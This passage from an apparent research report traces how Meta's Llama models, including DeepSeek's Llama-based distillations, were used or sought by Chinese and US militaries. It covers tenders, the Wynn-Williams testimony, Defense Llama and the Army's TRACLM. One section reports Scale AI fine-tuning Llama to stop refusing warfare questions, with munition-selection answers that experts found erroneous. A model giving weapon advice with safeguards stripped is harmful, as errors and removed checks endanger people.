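A tender shows that an organisation wants a system, but not whether the winning bidder delivers it or which model it uses. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military and defence-industry procurement records. She counted only three as likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work, and another fifteen as plausible but unconfirmed.

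As Haver describes them, none of the three requests mentions Llama. One buyer wanted a service to collect and analyse internet data, and another wanted early warning of infectious diseases from online signals. The third was a research institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which has been under US export restrictions since 2020. In August 2024 it asked for a tool that worked through an "OpenAI interface", and Haver infers that it was likely seeking OpenAI's technology. She may be right, but many programs that run other models, including Llama, copy OpenAI's interface so that software can switch between them. The institute may therefore have been specifying a technical format and leaving the choice of model open.

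The closest thing to a military product containing Llama is the "Tianji military large model" from DataExa, a Xiamen company that lists PLA theatre commands among its clients. DataExa advertises Tianji for more than 70 military uses. In October 2023 it said it had developed Tianji on a platform that included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, and Haver judges it likely that several of these models went into the product. If so, a supplier was working with Llama within months of Llama 2's release. This is the company's own claim, though, and DataExa doesn't say what Llama did in Tianji or which client, if any, used that part. Confirming a deployment would take evidence such as a delivery record that names the model or testimony from people who work with it, and none seems to be public for any PLA or police system built on Llama.

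A DataExa video from November 2023 shows Tianji's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. In September 2024, the company applied for a patent on fine-tuning military models, using Qwen as the base.

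## DeepSeek's Llama-based models and the Chinese military's turn to DeepSeek

DataExa's change of base was part of a wider move towards Chinese models. During 2025, the PLA began to request DeepSeek by name in its tenders. DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. However, it had released six smaller models along with R1, two of them built on Llama, so some of the systems that Chinese military users call DeepSeek probably run on Meta's weights.

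### How DeepSeek made its Llama models

R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out its working, which often runs to thousands of tokens, and it can check a step or try another approach as it goes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to do this. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek gave the model problems that a program could mark, such as mathematics questions with a single answer and coding tasks with tests. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. The program gave each answer a reward r, which depended on whether the result was right and whether the answer followed the required format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

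A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, 4 of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the 4 and less likely to write answers like the 12. Nobody has to write out a model solution.

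DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, with ordinary fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning.

The examples for the smaller models came from the middle of this process. DeepSeek had a partly trained R1 write several solutions to each of a large number of problems, threw out the wrong and unreadable ones, and kept about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly reused from the training of an earlier chat model. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples, as a step towards the finished R1. It used the same examples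 to fine-tune four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

This was the simpler kind of distillation, which uses only the teacher's written answers. The richer kind is awkward when teacher and student have different vocabularies. DeepSeek mainly wanted to demonstrate the method, so it did no reinforcement learning on the six models, although it expected that this would make them much better. In a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, it said it also wanted to give more people access to capable models that use less energy.

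The fine-tuning was cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, it trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens. By the compute rule, this takes 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 5,800 A100-hours, which cost $12,000 at $2 an hour. Meta had pretrained the same model on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 times as many, which would cost about $22 million by the same arithmetic. Producing the examples must have cost DeepSeek far more than the fine-tuning, since it had to build most of R1 first.

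### Llama and Qwen with the same teacher

DeepSeek gave Meta's and Alibaba's models the same examples, which makes its results the nearest thing to an experiment in replacing Llama. The scores are the average percentage of questions that each model got right per attempt:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
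| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Qwen2.5-32B did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B with less than half as many parameters, so it needs less than half the memory and computing per token. On AIME, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model came within half a point of the Llama model. These small differences mean little, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and Qwen2.5-32B's lead of 2.6 points is less than one problem. When DeepSeek took each model's most common answer over 64 attempts, the Llama model solved 26 problems and Qwen2.5-32B solved 25. Llama's lead on GPQA Diamond is more likely to be real, because larger models usually remember more facts, but it is only about six questions out of 198.

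The comparison between the two small models is less fair to Llama. Alibaba had specialised its 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics before DeepSeek used it, which probably explains its lead on AIME. The Llama model did slightly better at programming. DeepSeek also made no Qwen-based model of similar size to compare with the large Llama, although it could have used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, three months before Meta released Llama 3.3.

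DeepSeek ran another test that separates the teacher's contribution from the base model's. It trained Qwen2.5-32B directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without any examples from R1. This model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the version distilled from R1. Both had the same base, so R1's examples account for the difference. The base still matters, since R1's examples could hardly have taught a random network to reason, but R1 was harder to replace because several bases would have worked.

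Without Llama, DeepSeek would have released the same R1 but only four distilled models, or perhaps five if it had used a Qwen model in place of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### The Wynn-Williams testimony

The distilled models became the basis for a much larger claim in the US Senate. On 9 April 2025, Wynn-Williams (2025), a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told a subcommittee that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. She also saw a "straight line" from the briefings on artificial intelligence that Facebook had given Chinese officials since 2015 to the reports of Chinese military models built on Llama. In her later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she went further and wrote that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama and would not have been possible without it.

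A Meta spokesman, Ryan Daniels, called the testimony "divorced from reality" and "riddled with false claims", according to The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* (2025). He gave details about whether Meta operates services in China but did not address DeepSeek. For Meta's view of Llama's role, both The Hill and CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government* cited a 2024 statement by another spokesman, Andy Stone. Responding to the news about ChatBIT, Stone had called the alleged role of "a single and outdated version" of an American model irrelevant, because China was investing heavily and its companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. This is the substitution claim, but Stone made it about ChatBIT and did not address how DeepSeek built R1.

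The technical record contradicts Wynn-Williams on R1. In the notes published with the models, DeepSeek lists V3-Base as the starting point for R1, and Llama only as the starting point for two of the distilled models. The designs also differ too much for R1 to be a retrained Llama, since Meta's weights would have to be almost completely rebuilt to fit into V3-Base. V3-Base consists largely of small feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, while every Llama available at the time used all its weights for every token.

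Wynn-Williams supported her written claim with a link to an Amazon article about running the distilled Llama models on its cloud service. Those models are derived from Llama, but she treated them as DeepSeek's main model. In the same sentence, she wrote that the Chinese models need about a tenth of the computing power that Llama does, which is roughly right for R1 but wrong for the distilled models. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1. The distilled models are the same size as the Llama models they came from and usually take more computing per answer, because they write out their working first.

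For Qwen 3, she cited only a news article about its release. Qwen 3's code is very similar to Llama's, but Alibaba reports that it pretrained the weights itself.

She also had no inside knowledge of Llama. She joined Facebook in 2011 and stayed for nearly seven years, leaving about five years before Meta released the first LLaMA. Her account is first-hand evidence about the meetings with Chinese officials, but those briefings began two years before Google researchers published the transformer. The researchers behind ChatBIT needed only model weights that had been circulating on the internet since March 2023.

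A weaker version of Wynn-Williams's claim is easier to defend. DeepSeek's first general-purpose model followed LLaMA's design closely, and DeepSeek's engineers no doubt learned from Meta's papers, as others did. Whether that help was significant depends on how long they would have taken without it, and she offered no evidence about this.

### "R1-70B" in a military hospital

The first known PLA uses of DeepSeek were in hospitals. In early 2025, the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command said it had authorised "R1-70B" to suggest treatment plans to doctors, according to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*. The hospital said it stored and processed all data on local servers. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said places like hospitals gave the PLA a "controlled environment for experimentation"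 before it moved to riskier uses.

DeepSeek released only one R1 model with 70 billion parameters, which it made from Llama 3.3 70B. The hospital's doctors were therefore getting suggestions from a modified Llama, unless the hospital got the name wrong or used a model that somebody else had made. This is a fairly safe inference from the name, but the hospital hasn't published the model's files.

The hospital may not have thought of the model as American. DeepSeek named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which departs from Meta's rule that a derivative's name must begin with "Llama". Users then shortened the name. The program Ollama, for example, offers the model as deepseek-r1:70b. DeepSeek released the whole R1 series under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, but also stated that the 70-billion-parameter model came from Llama 3.3 and was originally under Meta's licence. DeepSeek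 could not remove Meta's conditions from Meta's weights, so the ban on military use arguably still applied, although lawyers could dispute whether treating patients in a military hospital is a military use.

This version is a practical choice because full R1 has almost ten times as many parameters, and so needs almost ten times as much memory at the same precision, which is a lot of hardware for one hospital. Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's, packaged the smaller model for its customers. Ascend's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, a page in Huawei's model library, lists one Ascend server as the minimum requirement, with the model split across eight chips. A buyer could therefore have Chinese chips, Chinese software and a model with a Chinese brand name, but still be running weights that Meta had trained.

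That would embarrass an official who had promised a fully domestic system, but it would give Meta no control over the hospital. A user who relies on Llama in this way needs Meta only for future versions, and can use another developer's models instead.

In a joint report that November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned that American companies could be using Chinese models without knowing it, because developers can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Similarly, a buyer of "R1-70B" in China could be using a model built on Meta's Llama without knowing it.

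### Counting tenders

Reuters published the most widely quoted count in October 2025, after reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. According to the version in the Taipei Times, a dozen tenders that PLA organisations issued that year indicated the use of DeepSeek, while only one referred to Qwen. The count covers only the tenders Reuters had seen, so the true ratio may be different. It also counts brand names, and four of the six distilled DeepSeek models are modified Qwen models, so a unit that asked for DeepSeek could have ended up with weights from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta.

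The same week, the Jamestown Foundation published *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a larger study co-authored by Sunny Cheung, who had written about ChatBIT a year earlier. It found dozens of notices on the PLA's procurement platform over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that this is a small number for a platform with around 25,000 new notices a day. Most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with computers. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its machines mainly around Huawei processors. Reuters saw the study before publication and could not verify all the tenders in it.

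Cheung and Lau also read PLA researchers' writing on DeepSeek. Many of the researchers were enthusiastic and connected it with "algorithmic sovereignty", the aim of relying less on Western technology, but their technical claims are often doubtful. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air-defence academy considered R1 too large for small drones and ground robots and suggested the "more compact" V3, as Cheung and Lau put it. But R1 is a further trained V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. Another paper put DeepSeek's size at an eighth of GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never disclosed. Perhaps these researchers had one of the distilled models in mind. If so, articles about the military value of "DeepSeek" may sometimes also be about Qwen or Llama.

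Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional planning team would need 48 hours. That would give the human planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so either the assessments were very shallow or the comparison was not serious. Reuters couldn't verify the claim, or establish whether all the products in the patents and tenders it reviewed had been built.

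The better evidence for a switch comes from organisations that had earlier worked with Llama. The aircraft design institute in Chengdu almost certainly took part in the 2024 study in which Llama 2 helped steer a radar jammer. By June 2025, two of its researchers had published work on drone swarms with GPT and DeepSeek, and Cheung and Lau count the institute among DeepSeek's supporters. In June 2024, the journal *China Security and Protection* published a police proposal for using Llama, and eleven months later it published an article on what DeepSeek could do for the security industry. According to Cheung and Lau, most police applications were still pilots, and officers mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents.

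By 2026 the PLA was asking for a wider range of Chinese models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of the House committees' findings, mentions DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, which the military had considered running on isolated internal networks for software development. Other uses included writing medical records and supporting clinical decisions. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees also found an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. At least one PLA buyer wanted a Chinese model three months before R1 came out, so DeepSeek's success didn't start the move to domestic models, though it probably sped it up.

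### Sixteen H100s for "DeepSeek-70B"

CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) contains the most detailed hardware request. Cole McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA had published over three years, and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In August 2025, for example, a unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise attack and defence, that could work with DeepSeek and other large models to carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

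The House committees' report quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. That notice may be for a later stage of the Anhui purchase or for a separate purchase whose buyer copied the wording, so anyone counting the published examples could easily count one project twice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China. It wanted them for modelling the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects, using "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's "Qwen-32B". Such modelling can help predict how an aircraft or ship will appear on radar or to a heat-seeking sensor, although a language model would more likely write simulation code or analyse results than simulate the physics directly. There is no public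 sign that the laboratory got the chips.

DeepSeek has never released a model officially named "DeepSeek-70B". The name most likely refers, again, to the distilled Llama 3.3, which others were also calling by the short name at the time. Documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng processors describes "DeepSeek 70B" as a model distilled from R1 into Llama 70B. *DeepSeek 私有化部署和一体机*, a February 2025 lecture in Beijing on installing DeepSeek on one's own machines, also uses "DeepSeek-70b" in discussing how companies run the distilled and full versions (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory's pair also matches the two largest distilled models, which have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, the second built on Qwen. But "Qwen-32B" could equally be one of the 32-billion-parameter models that Alibaba released under its own name.

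The laboratory seems much more likely to have meant the Llama-based model than the other candidate, DeepSeek LLM 67B, from November 2023. This is less certain than for the hospital, whose label included "R1". DeepSeek trained the 67B model's weights from scratch, so if the laboratory meant that one, no Meta weights were involved. Its size might be rounded to 70B, and a laboratory with an old system to maintain might still have asked for it. But by May 2025 the model was eighteen months old, DeepSeek had replaced it several times, and people normally called it 67B.

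At two bytes per weight, the two models together take up about 204 gigabytes, which would fit on three H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for ordinary fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs roughly 1,100. The laboratory may therefore have wanted to train the model further on its own data. This is a guess, because sixteen chips are also two standard Nvidia servers, and the laboratory may have had many users or other work for them.

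McFaul and Bresnick use the request to argue for tighter controls on chips. They write that China's leading commercial laboratories, rather than its government, develop the country's best models, and that many of these models were trained on American-designed chips before the PLA adopted them. If "DeepSeek-70B" is a Llama derivative, it fits their argument less well, because Meta did most of the training in its own data centres and then gave the model away, which no export control on chips would have prevented. The case still supports tighter controls in another way, since the laboratory could download the weights for free but had to look for a hardware supplier.

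### The switch as evidence about 2023

By 2025, PLA users didn't need Llama because they had several Chinese models to choose from. Even those who were probably running Meta's weights could have replaced them easily. The distilled Qwen2.5-32B would have given the hospital or the laboratory similar results on less than half the hardware. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that some military-linked researchers had also trained models on outputs from the systems of two other American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

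The PLA's later purchases of DeepSeek can show that it eventually had a substitute for Llama. They don't show how long it would otherwise have had to wait for one, so they don't prove that it never needed Llama. For example, suppose two military laboratories both ask for DeepSeek in 2025. One learned to fine-tune and test language models on LLaMA from April 2023, while the other waited until Alibaba released the first Qwen models that August. Llama would have saved the first laboratory about four months, and perhaps more if the early practice helped it later, but the two tenders would look the same.

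Chinese alternatives to Llama were much weaker in early 2023 than in 2025. Tsinghua and Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B in March, a few weeks after LLaMA, but it had only 6 billion parameters. Baichuan's first model followed in June, Qwen in August and DeepSeek LLM 67B in November. Users who wanted a large downloadable model therefore had no good Chinese substitute for Llama for months rather than years. That estimate is rough because it depends on what the user needed. A unit that only wanted Chinese summaries could have used ChatGLM almost from the start.

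The tenders can't show whether PLA units left Llama because Chinese models had become better or because their superiors wanted domestic products, since both motives were present in 2025 and favored the same choice. The first motive would make the switch evidence that Llama was technically replaceable, but units acting on the second might have switched even if Llama were the better choice.

The two periods are also hard to compare because most of what is known about Llama in the PLA comes from research papers and patent applications, while most of what is known about DeepSeek comes from tenders. A researcher can download a model without buying anything, so the early use of Llama would have left few tenders even if it had been widespread. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from the earlier period, 2023 and 2024, but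 it covers AI for command, surveillance and targeting in general. It mentions evidence that the PLA was using language models trained on American chips, but that description fits Llama as well as most Chinese models of the time.

McFaul and Bresnick announced in April 2026 that CSET would publish a separate study of the PLA's purchases of language models. It was not among the newest titles on CSET's *Reports* page in October. A list of the models that PLA units named in each request, with dates going back to 2023, would show when they first asked for Chinese models and whether any had asked for Llama before that.

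## Llama in the US and allied militaries

On 4 November 2024, three days after the news about ChatBIT, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security despite the licence's ban on military use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, explained the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024). He listed 14 companies that would bring Llama to the government but named no military command or intelligence agency. The companies included cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM), arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril, data companies such as Palantir and Scale AI, and consultancies.

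Most of the uses he described were office or workshop tasks. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults sooner. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models on their clouds for sensitive government data. Lockheed Martin used Llama to write code and analyse data, and also put it into an internal text tool with more than 40,000 users, though some may never have used the part that runs on Llama. Scale AI's project was the closest to combat. The company was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses.

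Clegg argued that the world would probably settle on one open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. China was investing heavily in open models, and he thought American security and the American economy would benefit if the standard were American. His argument supports giving models to everybody, but it doesn't show that US forces would gain more than others from a file anyone can download.

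Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, doubted that Meta was reacting to the ChatBIT report, because the company could hardly have signed up so many partners in a few days. But he thought Meta was partly motivated by the kind of criticism that followed the report, such as that of Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had cited ChatBIT as a reason for export controls on American AI.

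### Permission for allies

According to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that Meta was giving similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries are the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, confirmed in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that they had had access since late 2024. He also extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions.

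Kaplan's examples of military use were all American, so it is unclear whether any allied force had acted on Meta's permission to use Llama. Under its ordinary licence, Meta withholds models that handle images, including all of Llama 4, from companies based in the European Union. A French or German arms company would presumably need separate terms to use them, and Kaplan didn't mention any.

### Defense Llama

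Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, announced its military model on the same day as Clegg's post. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that follow the Defense Department's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Scale called the dataset vast but didn't say how large it was or which size of Llama 3 it had used. It intended the model for military planners, operators and intelligence staff, who could use it only through Donovan, Scale's platform for government customers.

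In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who led Scale's federal work, said the company built Defense Llama because commercial developers train their models to refuse many questions about warfare. The models refused even when approved officials asked on secure networks. An officer in an exercise might be advised to seek a diplomatic solution. Scale used fine-tuning to reduce these refusals and human feedback to make the answers sound like intelligence reports, drawing on US intelligence agencies' existing style guides.

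Tadross said some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations, already had the model, but he wouldn't name the units or networks. So Scale must have been working with Llama 3 before Meta announced the exception. Meta had presumably agreed to this privately, since Scale called the model a collaboration with Meta.

Scale published no performance figures with the announcement. A later product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, mentions tests that Scale designed for the Defense Department but gives no scores. ChatBIT's developers did publish its lead over Vicuna, though they measured it with BLEU and ROUGE, which are poor measures of accuracy.

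In a demonstration for reporters, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and another commercial model. He asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure with a civilian facility nearby. Defense Llama answered at length, mentioning the hardness of the target, the distance to the civilians, the surroundings and the time available, while the other model apologised and said the question was outside its scope. The other model also refused to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which Defense Llama covered in several paragraphs. This shows that the fine-tuning had made the model willing to answer, but Scale would have needed specialists to judge whether the answers were good.

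The Intercept (2024) discusses an example from Scale's website in which a user asks which JDAMs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The chatbot recommends three bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds.

Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer. It included a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States doesn't have, and it gave the wrong warhead version for two of the weapons. He also objected that the question asked only about JDAMs, which excluded the weapons that forces normally choose to limit collateral damage. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs a weapons research company, thought the answer would be most dangerous for someone without specialist knowledge, who would be less likely to notice the errors. Wes Bryant, a retired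 Air Force targeting officer, said no US targeting team was using such a model to choose weapons and that anyone who suggested it would be ridiculed.

Scale replied that it was ridiculous to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed model, and it added the caption "for demo purposes only". This is a reasonable defence of the model, because the answer in the picture may not have come from Defense Llama, but Scale still chose the example to advertise a product it described as accurate. Scale didn't answer when The Intercept asked whether military customers used the model in this way.

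### The US Army's TRACLM

A smaller project inside the US Army is much better documented. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three versions of TRACLM, a model that the Army's Research and Analysis Center adapted to military vocabulary. The centre had used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise documents on classified networks in an October 2022 experiment, four months before Meta released the first LLaMA. T0 did well in many cases but had trouble with Army jargon.

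The team downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, totaling over 80 million tokens. For the second version, it continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B with five passes over this text, then fine-tuned the model on Stanford's Alpaca examples. The two stages took eight hours on eight Nvidia A40 chips. Meta had trained the same model on 2 trillion tokens, about 5,000 times as many as the Army used for continued pretraining, counting all five passes. The estimated ratio for ChatBIT was about 6,700, so both armies' researchers added similarly little training relative to Meta's.

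For the third version, the team switched to Mistral 7B and had another of Mistral AI's models turn the Army publications into about 500,000 questions with answers. It tested all three versions on 577 multiple-choice questions from Army courses and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The scores are percentages:

| Version | Base model | Army course questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 | RedPajama-INCITE 3B | 31.5 | 24.2 |
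| TRACLM-v2 | Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 44.6 |
| TRACLM-v3 | Mistral 7B | 69.9 | 61.3 |

The team changed both the base model and the training data with each new version, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the gain on Army questions. The rise in MMLU score between the second and third versions probably came more from Mistral's model than from the new data, because Army manuals contain little of what MMLU tests. The team used Llama 2 for only one version and built the versions before and after it on other free models.

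Ruiz and Sell's paper came out in October 2024, before Meta announced the exception. The Llama 2 policy banned all military use, including by the US Army. Unless the centre had a private agreement with Meta, it was breaking the same rule that Meta accused the Chinese researchers of breaking a few weeks later.

### Special forces, laptops and headsets

In September 2025, Meta (2025) published a list of military projects that includes SOFChat, a chatbot that the start-up Legion Intelligence built for US Special Operations Command. According to Meta, SOFChat lets special forces write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. Meta gave no baseline for either figure and didn't separate Llama's contribution from that of the rest of the software. Reports written with SOFChat may also need more checking. Kaplan mentioned a pilot with an Army support command that uses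 AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs.

Meta's headset project with Anduril has a weaker connection to Llama. In May 2025 they announced headsets that would show soldiers information from Lattice, Anduril's software for combining battlefield data. The announcement (COTS Journal, *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military*) mentions Llama as part of Meta's wider support for national security. *Meta Reunites With Fired Oculus Founder Palmer Luckey to Develop Military XR Headsets* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the headsets would combine Llama models with Lattice. This describes a plan and does not show that soldiers have used Llama this way.

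Meta's list also included EdgeRunner AI, which had made a Llama-based model for laptops that work without an internet connection. A month later, the company described a new military model in *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), this one based on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The company fine-tuned it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, then compared it with GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger closed model, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but some of the test sets were too small to detect even large differences. For example, the model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the 142 cyber questions at medium reasoning effort, and that difference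 was not significant.

EdgeRunner wrote the tests and keeps them secret, although three Army officers checked most of the questions. Its product can run many models, so it may still offer Llama. EdgeRunner switched to an OpenAI model for its main published result, which suggests that Llama wasn't hard to replace once another American company had released a good small model. The study still used a modified Llama 3.3 70B to grade the military answers.

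### Use in 2026

There seems to be no public figure for how many people in the US military use Llama in 2026, and no confirmation that Defense Llama or SOFChat still runs on it. The most visible new systems use other models. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, opened a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). OpenAI said in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would supply ChatGPT. The department added ChatGPT and Grok, which are closed models like Gemini, on 31 August. By then the platform had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

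In May, the department announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. Armed Forces Press' *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds Oracle. Meta isn't on either list. The department wanted open models, but it turned to Nvidia, for its Nemotron family, and to Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released an open model.

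The department was also replacing Anthropic's Claude on classified systems after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of that work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He mentioned ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, Palantir's system for military operations, and said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model.

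Llama has probably lost ground to these systems, but it may still run in many places. Amazon and Microsoft can host it on the same government clouds as other models, and a unit that has downloaded the weights needs no new contract with Meta. Scale AI, now 49 percent owned by Meta, has expanded its business with the Pentagon. *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the new contract is worth five times as much as the previous one, from September 2025. However, the new contract is for data analysis and decision support, and Gokmen does not link it to Defense Llama.

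### Authorised and unauthorised users

Kaplan gave three reasons why Llama suits secret work. A government can run it without sending data to another company, fine-tune it on classified material and install it on devices in the field. All three apply equally to a Chinese institute. The differences lie in what surrounds the weights:

| | US or allied military user | Chinese military user |
|---|---|---|
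| Weights | free download | the same files |
| Permission from Meta | yes, since late 2024 or 2025 | no, but Meta can hardly enforce the ban |
| Hosting | American clouds for sensitive data, or own servers | own servers or Chinese providers |
| Outside help | Meta's partners, such as Scale AI | Chinese suppliers, such as DataExa |
| Closed American models | for US forces, under contract | no authorised access |

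Until November 2024, Meta's ban on military use held back American contractors more than the PLA. Meta could sue a company such as Lockheed Martin for ignoring the licence, while the AMS researchers had little to fear. The exception Meta made that month mainly removed a disadvantage that its own licence had created.

Hosting and contractor support are advantages for US forces, but they don't depend on open weights, because the same companies supply closed models. The Intercept notes that Scale announced a language model on a classified US network in 2023, and that US Africa Command had bought access to OpenAI's services through Microsoft by the time Meta announced the exception. If Meta had licensed Llama's weights only to the US government and its contractors, US forces could have had the same hosting and support, and the PLA would have had to steal the weights or do without them.

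An exclusive licence would have had a drawback, however. The Army's team trained TRACLM-v2 with Axolotl, a free program developed outside the Army, and with Stanford's Alpaca examples. Stanford's researchers made those examples to fine-tune LLaMA, and might not have done so if Meta had kept its models secret. US forces benefit when thousands of outside developers build such tools, although the developers generally publish them, so Chinese researchers can use them too.

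US forces with better hardware can also make better use of the same weights. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven H100s, which US companies are not allowed to export to China. This advantage comes from American chips and export controls, and it matters much less for small models, such as the ones TRACLM-v2 and ChatBIT started from, which a single data-centre chip can run.

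The claim that openness favours the releasing country's military is therefore weak when applied to direct use. US forces probably used Llama more than the PLA did, but they also had closed American models as an alternative. Clegg's argument about a global standard is harder to test, because any benefit would come from other countries' long-term dependence on American models. The early signs are discouraging, since Chinese military institutes moved to Qwen and DeepSeek with little apparent difficulty.

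Meta has since dropped the distinction between authorised and unauthorised militaries for at least one model, Muse Glimmer. Its licence gives the PLA and the US Army the same rights to use the model.

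## Nvidia and AI Singapore: developers that started on Llama and moved on

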